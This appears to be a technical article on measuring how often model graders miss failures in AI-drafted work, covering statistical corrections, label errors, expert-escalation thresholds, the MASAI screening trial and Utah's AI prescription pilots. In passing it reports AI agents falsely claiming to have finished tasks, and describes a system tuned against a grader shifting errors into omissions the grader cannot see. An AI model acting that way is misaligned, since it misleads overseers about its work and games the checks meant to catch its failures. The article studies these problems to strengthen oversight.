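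The correction is more useful for tracking changes in the base rate. If the flag rate rises from 5.75% to 7.25% and the grader's error rates stay the same, the base rate has risen by about two percentage points, and a small mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate hardly affects that figure. The error rates can also differ between kinds of output, for example if a grader is worse on long notes than on short ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that lets the rates vary between groups.

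### How many expert labels a model grader can save

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the experts' labels and uses the grader to improve them. The grader judges every draft, and experts label a random sample. The team then adjusts the experts' figure according to whether the grader flagged more of the sample than of the drafts as a whole:

$$\hat{b} = b_{\text{experts}} + \lambda\,(F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{sample}})$$

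The weight λ determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose experts find 12 failures in 1,000 random drafts, or 1.2%. The grader flagged 6% of those drafts but only 5.75% of all drafts, so the sample may contain slightly more failures than usual. Subtracting the full difference (λ = 1) lowers the estimate to 0.95%. But most of the flags are false alarms, so most of that difference is noise, and the adjusted estimate would have about five times the variance of the experts' figure alone. The best value of λ is about 0.14, which gives 1.17%. If experts have confirmed that the grader caught failures in 0.8% of all drafts, the estimated miss rate is 1 − 0.8/1.17, or 32%.

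*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives a limit on how many expert labels a grader can replace. The limit applies to any estimate that is right on average and combines a random sample of expert labels with any number of yes-or-no verdicts from the grader. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', the grader can replace at most a share ρ² of the expert labels.

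They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the grader is right no more often than the system it grades. In that case, a team needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the grader, however many drafts the grader judges. A system that fails 1% of the time is right 99% of the time, so the limit applies to any grader that is right 99% of the time or less.

For the invented grader, ρ² is only about 0.10, so about 900 expert labels combined with the grader's results are as good as 1,000 labels alone, saving roughly $1,500. The saving is small mainly because of false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the saving to 35% of the labels, even if the miss rate stayed at 20%.

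High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If a system fails 5% of the time and a grader flags a random 5% of its outputs, the grader's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time but give no information about which outputs failed. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

In the experiments, the possible saving stayed below half in nearly every case. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was a weak model, Llama 2 7B, judged by much stronger ones. Letting the grader give probabilities increased the savings somewhat. These models are old now, but the limit is mathematical and doesn't depend on them. The limit can be avoided when checking is much easier than doing the work, which is often true of exact checks. For example, looking up whether a case exists is much easier than writing the brief that cites it.

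Prediction-powered inference also needs the experts' sample to resemble the drafts in use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that it gives biased results when the failure rate differs between the two, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Under that condition, a team can use a sample with many planted errors for the Rogan–Gladen correction, but not for prediction-powered inference.

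### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods treat someone's labels as the truth. When failures are rare, a few wrong labels can ruin the result.

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital that tests a diagnostic AI system against labels that a language model has extracted from radiology reports. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had the disease. The labels identified all 1,000 but also marked 10% of the healthy patients as having the disease, adding 900 false cases. A perfect diagnostic system would find only the 1,000 real cases, so it would appear to detect only about 53% of cases.

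At a base rate of 1%, much smaller errors have the same effect. If labellers wrongly reject 1% of the acceptable drafts in the invented example, they add 99 false failures to the 100 real ones, and a perfect grader appears to miss about half of all failures. A second expert can correct this for about $3,000 by rereading only the 199 drafts labelled as failures.

Errors in human labels can also distort a measured miss rate. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared an AI system with trained human graders on 736,083 photographs from a Chinese eye-screening programme. Ophthalmologists then re-examined a sample of the images on which the system and the graders disagreed. Of 880 images that the graders had called diseased and the system had called healthy, 560 were healthy. Wang and colleagues estimated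 that only 1.2% of all the labels were wrong, but correcting for those errors raised the system's measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%.

That correction could only improve the system's measured performance, because the ophthalmologists re-examined only the images on which the graders and the system disagreed. If both had missed the disease in an image, nobody checked it again. A team that asks experts to settle only the cases where a model grader disagrees with the labels will overstate the grader's accuracy for the same reason.

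Failures that the labeller misses are harder to fix than drafts wrongly labelled as failures, and they matter most when the labeller and the grader overlook the same things. The overlapping expert from the previous section misses 35% of all failures but 70% of those that the model grader passes. If this expert labelled the 10,000 drafts, the labels would include 59 of the 80 failures the grader caught and only six of the 20 it missed. The measured miss rate would be 6 in 65, or 9%, when the true rate is 20%.

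Labels that are accurate overall can also be poor for the kind of failure that matters. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* compared labels that experts took from written reports with labels from re-examining the scans. Using the reports, the experts identified 98.7% of the abnormal scans but only 69.2% of those with a haemorrhage. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a recheck of 200 Japanese case reports found that 4% had a label that needed correcting, often because it left out something important.

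The best protection is to give the labellers better evidence than the grader had, which researchers often don't do. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for infection around the roots of teeth, found that in 34 of 44 studies the reference was someone's reading of the same image, or its source was unclear. If the image doesn't show the infection, the label and the system can both be wrong and still agree. Similarly, if a scribe's speech recognition drops the word "penicillin", an expert who compares the note with the transcript will find nothing missing. The expert would have to listen to the recording to catch the omission.

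Research on model graders has this weakness too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. No person audited the scoring decisions in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), although datasets with existing labels also support its main claims.

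### How a measured rate expires

A miss rate describes one grader working on one system's outputs, and it can change when either of them does.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same graders mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each grader's score was J = 1 − m − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, a grader built on Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked Qwen's answers and 0.09 when it marked Gemma's, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

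Reusing one model's error rates for the other can therefore make a comparison less accurate. In the biology test, a comparison that reused them ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one when the grader was weak and its quality differed enough between the models. A hospital that switches to a new scribe faces the same risk if it keeps using the miss rate it measured on the old one.

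A grader's miss rate can also rise because a team is improving the system being graded. Suppose 3% of the system's drafts are failures. The grader detects the failures in 2% of drafts and always misses those in the other 1%, so its miss rate is 33%. The team repeatedly changes the system, keeping only the changes that reduce the number of drafts the grader flags, until the detectable failures have fallen to 0.2% of drafts. Nothing in this process reduces the failures the grader misses, so they stay at 1% of drafts. The system now fails on 1.2% of drafts, and the grader's miss rate is 1% divided by 1.2%, or 83%.

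The system has improved, since its total failures have fallen by 60%. But 100 failures in every 10,000 drafts still reach users, the same number as before the tuning. A manager who sees flags on real failures fall by 90% might reasonably decide that expert review of the passed drafts is no longer needed, although those drafts are about as likely to be faulty as before.

Using the old miss rate makes this worse. If the grader raises no false alarms, it now flags 0.2% of drafts. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old miss rate of 33% then gives an estimated base rate of 0.3%, while the true rate is 1.2%.

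This example assumes that tuning doesn't affect the number of failures the grader can't detect, but tuning could increase it. If the grader penalises a tentative diagnosis that the transcript doesn't clearly support, the system may learn to leave the diagnosis out. This would replace a failure the grader can detect with an omission it probably can't.

A team that tunes its system against a grader needs a set of expert-labelled drafts that it never uses for tuning. A second model grader is only a partial substitute, because it may miss the same failures as the first. The team should measure the miss rate again whenever it changes the drafting system, the grader's model or prompt, or the kind of work it accepts.

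Rerunning a set of 300 planted errors costs $15 with the hypothetical model grader, so a team can do it after every change. Expert samples have to be smaller and continuous. Having an expert reread 100 passed drafts a week costs $78,000 a year. Over four weeks, those 400 drafts would usually include about one missed failure if the grader's miss rate hadn't changed, and about four if 1% of passed drafts had become faulty. The organisation would probably notice that increase within a month or two, but it could take most of a year to notice that misses had doubled.

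## Deciding which cases go to an expert

In the plans so far, an expert reads either every draft that the model grader passed or none of them. An organisation can usually do better by sending the expert only the drafts that are most likely to be faulty or would do the most harm.

Suppose a draft has a probability p of being a failure. Having an expert read it costs c, the expert catches a share s of the failures in such drafts, and each catch avoids a loss of L. The review avoids an expected loss of pLs, so it pays when

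$$p > \frac{c}{L \cdot s}$$

This is Chow's rule with an expert who sometimes misses failures. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for people who check AI drafts.

In the running example, the expert costs $15 and catches 65% of failures. At a loss of $10,000 per miss, expert review is worth its price when the chance of failure is above 15/6,500, or 0.23%. A draft that the model grader passed has a 0.21% chance of being a failure, just below that threshold, so the expert should skip it. At $20,000 per miss, the threshold is 0.12%, and the expert should read it. If the expert tends to overlook the same failures as the model grader and catches only 30% of them, the threshold at $10,000 rises to 0.5%.

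The 0.21% failure rate is an average over 9,425 passed drafts, and some are riskier than others. Suppose a score can identify a tenth of the drafts that includes 12 of the 20 missed failures. Each draft in that group has a 1.3% chance of failure, far above the threshold, while the rest have a 0.09% chance, well below it.

| Invented example, at $10,000 per miss | Passed drafts the expert reads | Misses per 10,000 drafts | Total per draft |
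|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader alone | 0 | 20 | $20.91 |
| Expert also reads the riskiest tenth | 943 | 12 | $14.53 |
| Expert reads everything | 9,425 | 7 | $22.05 |

Having an expert read every draft costs nearly the same as having an expert read none, but having one read only the right tenth saves more than $6 per draft. That saving depends on having a score that can be used to identify those drafts.

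### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to decide which cases go to an expert is to ask the model grader how confident it is. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this at Composo, where Fox and colleagues work. A version of GPT-5.6 read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how each would roll. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the weighting and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, although the predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Getting more labels for the low-confidence dice worked no better than choosing dice at random.

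Many models also assign a numerical probability to each possible verdict, which software can read directly without prompting the model for it. These probabilities can be overconfident too. Another method is to run the grader several times and count how often it gives the same verdict, but a model that overlooks a missing allergy once will often overlook it every time. Disagreement between two different graders reveals some of these errors, but it doesn't reveal the many errors that models share.

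A team can also train a small predictor on past failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests one against a model grader at finding "false successes", in which an AI agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. The predictor uses word frequencies and decision trees. When each method could send 10% of the runs to a person, the predictor found 72% of the false successes and the model grader found 13%. Choosing runs at random would have found 10%. Half of the predictor's flags were false alarms, which is a light burden for a reviewer. But a predictor like this needs labelled failures to learn from, and it may miss new kinds of failure.

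Any score needs *calibration*, which means checking it against actual outcomes. The team groups labelled drafts by score and counts the failures in each group. If 3 of 200 drafts with the same score failed, the estimated probability of failure for that score is 1.5%, whatever number the grader gave. This works even for a badly overconfident grader, provided that the drafts it scores as riskier fail more often.

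Calibration is hardest at the low probabilities that matter here. If a grader reports 97% confidence in a pass and that figure is accurate, the draft has a 3% chance of failing, which is 13 times the 0.23% threshold at $10,000 per miss. Cut-offs of 90% or 95% are therefore much too lenient for this example. To show that a group of drafts has a failure rate below 0.23%, a team would need about 1,300 labelled drafts from that group with no failures.

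### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to set a confidence threshold so that a model's verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. The model graders compare two texts and either pick the better one or abstain.

The method starts with a better measure of confidence. The model judges each pair of texts five times. Each time, its prompt includes several examples of one person's past choices, and it predicts which text that person would choose. The confidence is the winning text's average probability across these five "simulated annotators", so it is low when they disagree.

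On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to about 10. Examples with randomly assigned choices reduced the gap to 11 points, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating particular people.

To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues use about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. Suppose the aim is at most 10% disagreement. They start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how many verdicts meet it and how many of those differ from people's. From these counts they calculate an upper confidence limit on the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is below 10%, they lower the threshold slightly and test again. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed.

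For example, a threshold that accepts 200 verdicts with 12 disagreements would pass, because the upper limit is about 9%. With 16 disagreements it would fail, because the upper limit would be about 11%, even though the measured rate would be only 8%.

There is at least a 90% chance that the labelled sample leads to a threshold whose true rate of disagreement is within the target. Trying many thresholds doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the tests run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

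The last step is a cascade, in which a small, cheap model judges each comparison first. If its confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger model, and then to a third if the second model's confidence is also too low. Each model has its own confidence threshold, set using only the labelled comparisons that the earlier models left undecided. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so it meets the target if they all do.

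When GPT-4 judged every comparison in a set of chatbot conversations, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of the cascade's verdicts. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits.

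The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases resemble the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on texts from some AI systems and judging texts from others. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time, but it judged fewer comparisons.

### Extending the method

A cascade that declines 37% of cases would send 3,700 of every 10,000 drafts to an expert. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method that aims to resolve more cases automatically by looking for evidence first. The graders check answers to factual questions. If a grader is unsure, it reads the top three results of a web search and judges again, using a separate threshold for whether to accept the new judgment. Only the cases that remain uncertain would go to a person.

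With an error limit of 20%, one small model working from memory could judge 7% of the answers to a set of search-engine questions, and 82% when it could also search. But with a limit of 5%, none of the four graders could judge more than 2% of the answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. These graders were small models, and stronger ones could probably judge more. The formal proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches through many pairs. In the experiments, the average error still stayed within the limit.

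For clinical notes, the equivalent of a web search would be to give an uncertain grader the patient's medication record before asking a doctor. This only helps when the grader detects that it lacks information.

Jung and colleagues' method also works less well when the grader has more than two options. The model spreads its probability over all of them, so a low probability may reflect the number of options rather than doubt about the verdict. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into two steps. The first makes a shortlist that contains the human choice with, say, 90% probability. The second picks from the shortlist or abstains, and when the human choice is on the shortlist, its picks match that choice at least 90% of the time. Together, the two steps guarantee 81% agreement.

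With ten options and a target of 81%, the two-step method met its target in more than 90% of random splits for every model and dataset in the main comparison. One-step versions did so in 48% to 79% of splits. The combined guarantee depends on the extra assumption that shortlists are at least as reliable when the model is confident enough to pick as in other cases. The data supported this assumption, but it may not hold elsewhere.

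A grader can be unsure because it lacks information about what experts would say, or because experts disagree. More labels can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. In Lail's study of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, a method targeting that kind removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty when each could send a tenth of the pairs for labelling. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

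That distinction is more useful for improving a grader than for deciding whether to release a draft, because even when experts would disagree about a draft, someone with the authority to decide still has to do so.

### Why agreement is the wrong target

These guarantees limit the average error among the verdicts the system keeps. The average gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight, and neither has to be rare for it to be low.

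If 1% of drafts are failures, a grader that passes every draft agrees with experts on 99% of them, so it meets a 95% agreement target without sending any to an expert, even though it misses every failure. Jung and colleagues' comparisons don't have this problem, because neither of the two texts is a rare case that the grader can ignore and still meet the target.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets, including card fraud, loan defaults and disease. This method gives each case a set of plausible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate. When one guarantee covered all cases together, the sets contained the true label for less than 1% of rare cases in the worst instances. Calibrating separately for each label raised the share of rare cases whose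 sets contained the true label by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

An organisation that wants to catch serious failures therefore needs a limit of a different form:

$$P(\text{released without expert review} \mid \text{serious failure}) \le \alpha$$

To set the threshold for sending cases to the expert, the team runs the grader on a sample of only serious failures and chooses a threshold that sends nearly all of them. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of serious failures would be missed, the team needs at least 59 failures, all of which must score above a threshold chosen in advance. As in any test of a miss rate, each class of serious failure needs its own sample of realistic failures.

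A limit on the share of serious failures that never reach the expert doesn't control how many the expert then misses. If 5% never reach the expert, and the expert misses 35% of the rest, about 38% still get through. The limit also doesn't cap the expert's workload, because a grader that can't tell failures from good drafts can meet it only by sending almost everything to the expert.

### Errors the grader is sure about

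Escalating uncertain cases can work well when a grader's confidence is lower on the verdicts it gets wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev, the grader that returns probabilities and writes no text, and passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new kinds of work, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to escalate 74% of the pairs to do so.

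If an organisation sends an expert only the verdicts with a confidence below 0.9, the expert will not see errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. In this study, these made up 12% to 21% of Jev's errors on pairs and 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. Jev's confidence was also a poorer guide when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one, which matters because drafting systems tend to produce fluent but wrong text.

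Omissions will probably cause the same problem, since a note that leaves out the allergy may give the grader no reason to be unsure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on model graders for agents that carry out transactions, cites earlier work in which models found few of the real errors in AI responses and repeated sampling didn't help.

A system that learns from its own escalations can also keep overestimating how reliable its drafts are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the system receives the expert's verdict only on the cases it sends. If the first few drafts at a certain confidence level happen to be good, the system starts to release drafts at that level unread. It then receives no more verdicts on them, so it can't correct an estimate that was too optimistic. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming that each level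 is as unreliable as the evidence allows, so it sends more cases at first. But the algorithm also assumes that reliability at each level stays constant, and a new version of the drafting system can change that reliability.

### Fixed triggers and random audits

A *fixed trigger* sends every case with a certain feature to an expert, regardless of the grader's result. A hospital might send every note that involves insulin or a blood thinner, and a company might send every contract above a certain value.

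If an insulin error costs $200,000, then under the threshold formula an expert should read any draft with more than about a 1 in 8,700 chance of containing one. To show that the grader's passes are that safe, a team would need some 26,000 labelled insulin drafts without a failure. Almost no organisation has that many, so it is simpler to send every insulin draft to an expert.

The same arithmetic can set the contract value above which a lawyer's review is worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $300 and catches 65% of bad clauses. If 1% of the contracts that the model grader passed contain a bad clause, and a bad clause costs 5% of the contract's value on average, the threshold is about $920,000.

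Code can apply most triggers, but it has to search the right documents. If a scribe leaves insulin out of a note, a trigger that looks for insulin only in the note will not fire. The trigger should also search the transcript and the patient's existing medication list.

Unusual inputs should also trigger expert review, because a grader's measured miss rate may not apply to them. Examples are a consultation in a language the team never tested, or a question that no approved guidance covers. Lail's method measures how far a new item is from the items that people have already labelled, so its warning doesn't depend on the grader's confidence. In a simulation where that confidence carried no information, adding this measure recovered much of the lost benefit. The study's real data varied too little in familiarity to test it. In Singh and colleagues' method, a case that fits neither class gets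 an empty set of labels and goes to a person.

Triggers cover only the dangers someone has thought of. A *random audit* gives every passed draft some chance of review, so it can find confident errors of a kind nobody expected. It also supplies the expert verdicts that Saketos and colleagues' system would otherwise lack. The team can sample some groups more heavily, but every group should keep some chance of review. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends more human ratings for the types of case in which the model's ratings are a poor guide to people's.

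Auditing drafts before release offsets part of the audit's cost by preventing some losses. In the example where the expert already reads the riskiest tenth, each remaining draft has a 0.09% chance of failure. If a miss costs $10,000, reading one of these drafts costs $15 but avoids about $6 of expected loss, for a net cost of about $9. An audit after release may avoid none of that loss.

### A screen that flags almost half

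Another way to reduce misses is to make the model grader flag answers much more readily and have experts rule out the false alarms. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives an example of such a screen. GPT-5.4-nano graded answers to clinical questions, flagging those that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. Three physicians then reviewed 120 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.

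The grader flagged 44% of the answers, including all of the 6.7% that a majority of the physicians judged unsafe. Only 15% of its flags were correct, but experts who read just the flagged answers would still have had less than half the work of reading everything.

Eight unsafe answers are too few to establish a miss rate, so Afrasyab assembled a second set with more of them, chosen without using the grader's verdicts. The grader caught all six answers that a majority of physicians called unsafe and passed 55% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0% to 39%.

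If the screen really misses nothing and 1% of an organisation's drafts are failures, it would flag about 4,555 of every 10,000 drafts, compared with 575 for the ordinary model grader. Only one in 46 flagged drafts would be a real failure. The extra reading would cost about $60,000 and catch 20 more failures, or about $3,000 per failure, compared with $10,875 per failure for having an expert read everything.

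However, this assumes that the expert judges every flagged draft correctly. If flags are so common that the expert treats flagged drafts like ordinary ones and misses 35% of the failures, the screen would catch 65 failures in 100, fewer than the 80 in the original plan.

Afrasyab also ran a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged far fewer answers. The two graders disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and in all but 15 of those only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged the answer. Physicians reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with Claude on all 46 that they could judge. Sending experts every disagreement would have given them a long list of false alarms. Disagreement is a useful reason to send a case to an expert only if the graders are about equally strict, or if the team has measured how often their disagreements involve real failures.

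The physicians' labels also needed checking. Afrasyab excluded from the sample of disagreements the ratings of one physician, who called 88% of the answers unsafe and repeated nearly identical reasons. The same physician had called 6% unsafe in the first set. Thresholds calibrated on such labels would have sent far too many cases to the experts.

### When experts are busy

The threshold formula assumes that another expert is always available for $15. But a hospital has a fixed number of reviewers, so each draft it sends them delays the other drafts.

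With limited time, experts should start with the cases where a minute of review avoids the most harm, ranked by pLs divided by review time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* tests this kind of ranking on a public benchmark with a budget to review 20% of answers. The ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

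Waiting times grow much faster than workload. For one reviewer and drafts that arrive at random, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before review begins:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+v}{2} \cdot t$$

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is occupied, t is the average time per review, and v measures how much review times vary. If reviews average ten minutes and v is 1, the average wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. A small increase in flags can therefore lengthen the wait enough that doctors stop waiting for the check.

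Delay should also count toward c. A longer queue raises c and therefore the threshold, so experts should read fewer drafts. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold depends on the current backlog. In their test on medical exam questions, once reviewers couldn't keep up, an algorithm that ignored the queue did much worse than one that took it into account.

This response makes sense for managing the queue but can be dangerous for patients. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring harder cases too. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows. The threshold for checking a draft then rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so more drafts go out unread when more of them are wrong.

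An organisation can avoid much of this by planning for the experts' workload. Suppose it handles 10,000 drafts a month, and experts read the 575 that the model grader flags, the riskiest 943 that it passes and a random 400 of the rest. At ten minutes each, that comes to about 320 hours of reading a month. To keep the experts busy no more than 80% of the time, the organisation needs 400 hours of their time, or about two and a half full-time people. With the suspicious screen, the flagged drafts alone would need about six.

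A long queue should also reduce expert review only for the cases chosen by score. If it can switch off the insulin trigger, the trigger offers no protection when staff are most rushed. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a full queue forces the system to accept the AI's answer. A hospital can instead hold the draft until someone has read it, or ask the doctor to write that note by hand.

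## Clinical designs that combine machine and expert review

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, tested breast screening in which experts spend more of their time on the riskiest cases. Its AI sorts X-ray images by risk and helps radiologists find suspicious areas. It doesn't grade text from another AI system, so its error rates don't indicate how well a model grader would check a clinical note. But MASAI measured how many failures got past the machine and the experts together in real care, which the studies of AI-written text described so far did not.

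### One radiologist or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in a mammography trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support.

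*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers. In an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, they detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that Sánchez notes was not statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase.

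Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, so the researchers counted misses by following the women for *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that these cancers are associated with more aggressive tumours, higher mortality and more invasive treatment. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some of them aren't misses, because the tumour grew after the scan or doesn't show up on a mammogram. Random assignment should spread those cancers about equally between the groups, so they shouldn't bias the comparison.

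Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

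That 20% margin allowed an increase of about 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The AI arrangement saves about 880 readings per 1,000 women, so the margin would have allowed about one extra interval cancer for every 2,500 readings saved. Nobody had to defend that trade-off, because the best estimate was fewer interval cancers as well as fewer readings.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, so about 20% and 26% of cancers were missed. The improvement is statistically significant, but it looks larger than the reduction in interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced during the follow-up, so similar cancers in the group without AI were not counted as misses. Finding them early may still have been worthwhile, because most were small,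 invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

The MASAI trial is also evidence against the concern, raised by the small eye-tracking study described earlier, that people stop looking once a machine has rated a case low-risk. If that effect had dominated, interval cancers should have risen, and they did not.

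The software still gives many interval cancers less than the top risk score. When researchers ran two versions on past mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so under MASAI's rule more than half of them would have gone to a single reader. The upgrade had improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already catching. A hospital that tests an upgraded model grader only on failures its doctors have already caught could similarly overestimate the improvement.

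A hospital could apply the MASAI rule to clinical notes by having one clinician read every note and a second read the riskiest. The trial does not support releasing low-risk notes unread, since a radiologist looked at every scan. A model grader may also make the same mistakes as the AI scribe that wrote the note. Screening software doesn't have this problem because the cancers it looks for are not a model's mistakes.

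### Prescriptions with less review over time

Utah is testing a design in which experts start by checking everything and gradually check less. State officials have waived rules that would stop AI programs from handling prescriptions, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The newest pilot began in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

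The physician is a gate in the first stage and an auditor after that.

If the first 100 patients had no serious errors, the 3/n rule would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 3%. If the true rate were one in 200, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious errors in that stage. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician notices every error, but physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of errors. If the reviewer catches only a share s of errors, the limit becomes 3/(ns).

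| Patients reviewed, no serious error found | Limit if the physician catches every error | Limit at 65% caught | Limit at one-third caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 4.6% | 9% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 250 (renewal pilot, first stage) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 (renewal pilot, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.37% | 0.72% |

The last two rows refer to an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Its numbers are larger, but a wrong decision about a heart drug will usually do much more harm than a wrong acne cream. A limit of 0.6% may therefore be good enough for Nolla while 0.24% is too high for some of Doctronic's renewals.

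The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a design with all three kinds of grader. Software first matches the name on a photographed pill bottle or label to the patient's verified identity and checks a national network for a more recent prescription. The AI then interviews the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. It must send unusual, complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. A model grader reviews every conversation, but the proposal doesn't give its miss rate.

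Physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third stage, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, but its list of 192 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. In the third stage, a routine-looking renewal of either could reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing it. Requiring a physician to review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs would prevent that, but the delay would add a risk, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner is also in danger.

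The first 1,250 patients are too few to answer the question for each drug, because they average fewer than seven per drug across 192 drugs. If 50 of them took a blood thinner and the physicians found no serious errors in that group, the upper limit on its serious error rate would still be about 6%.

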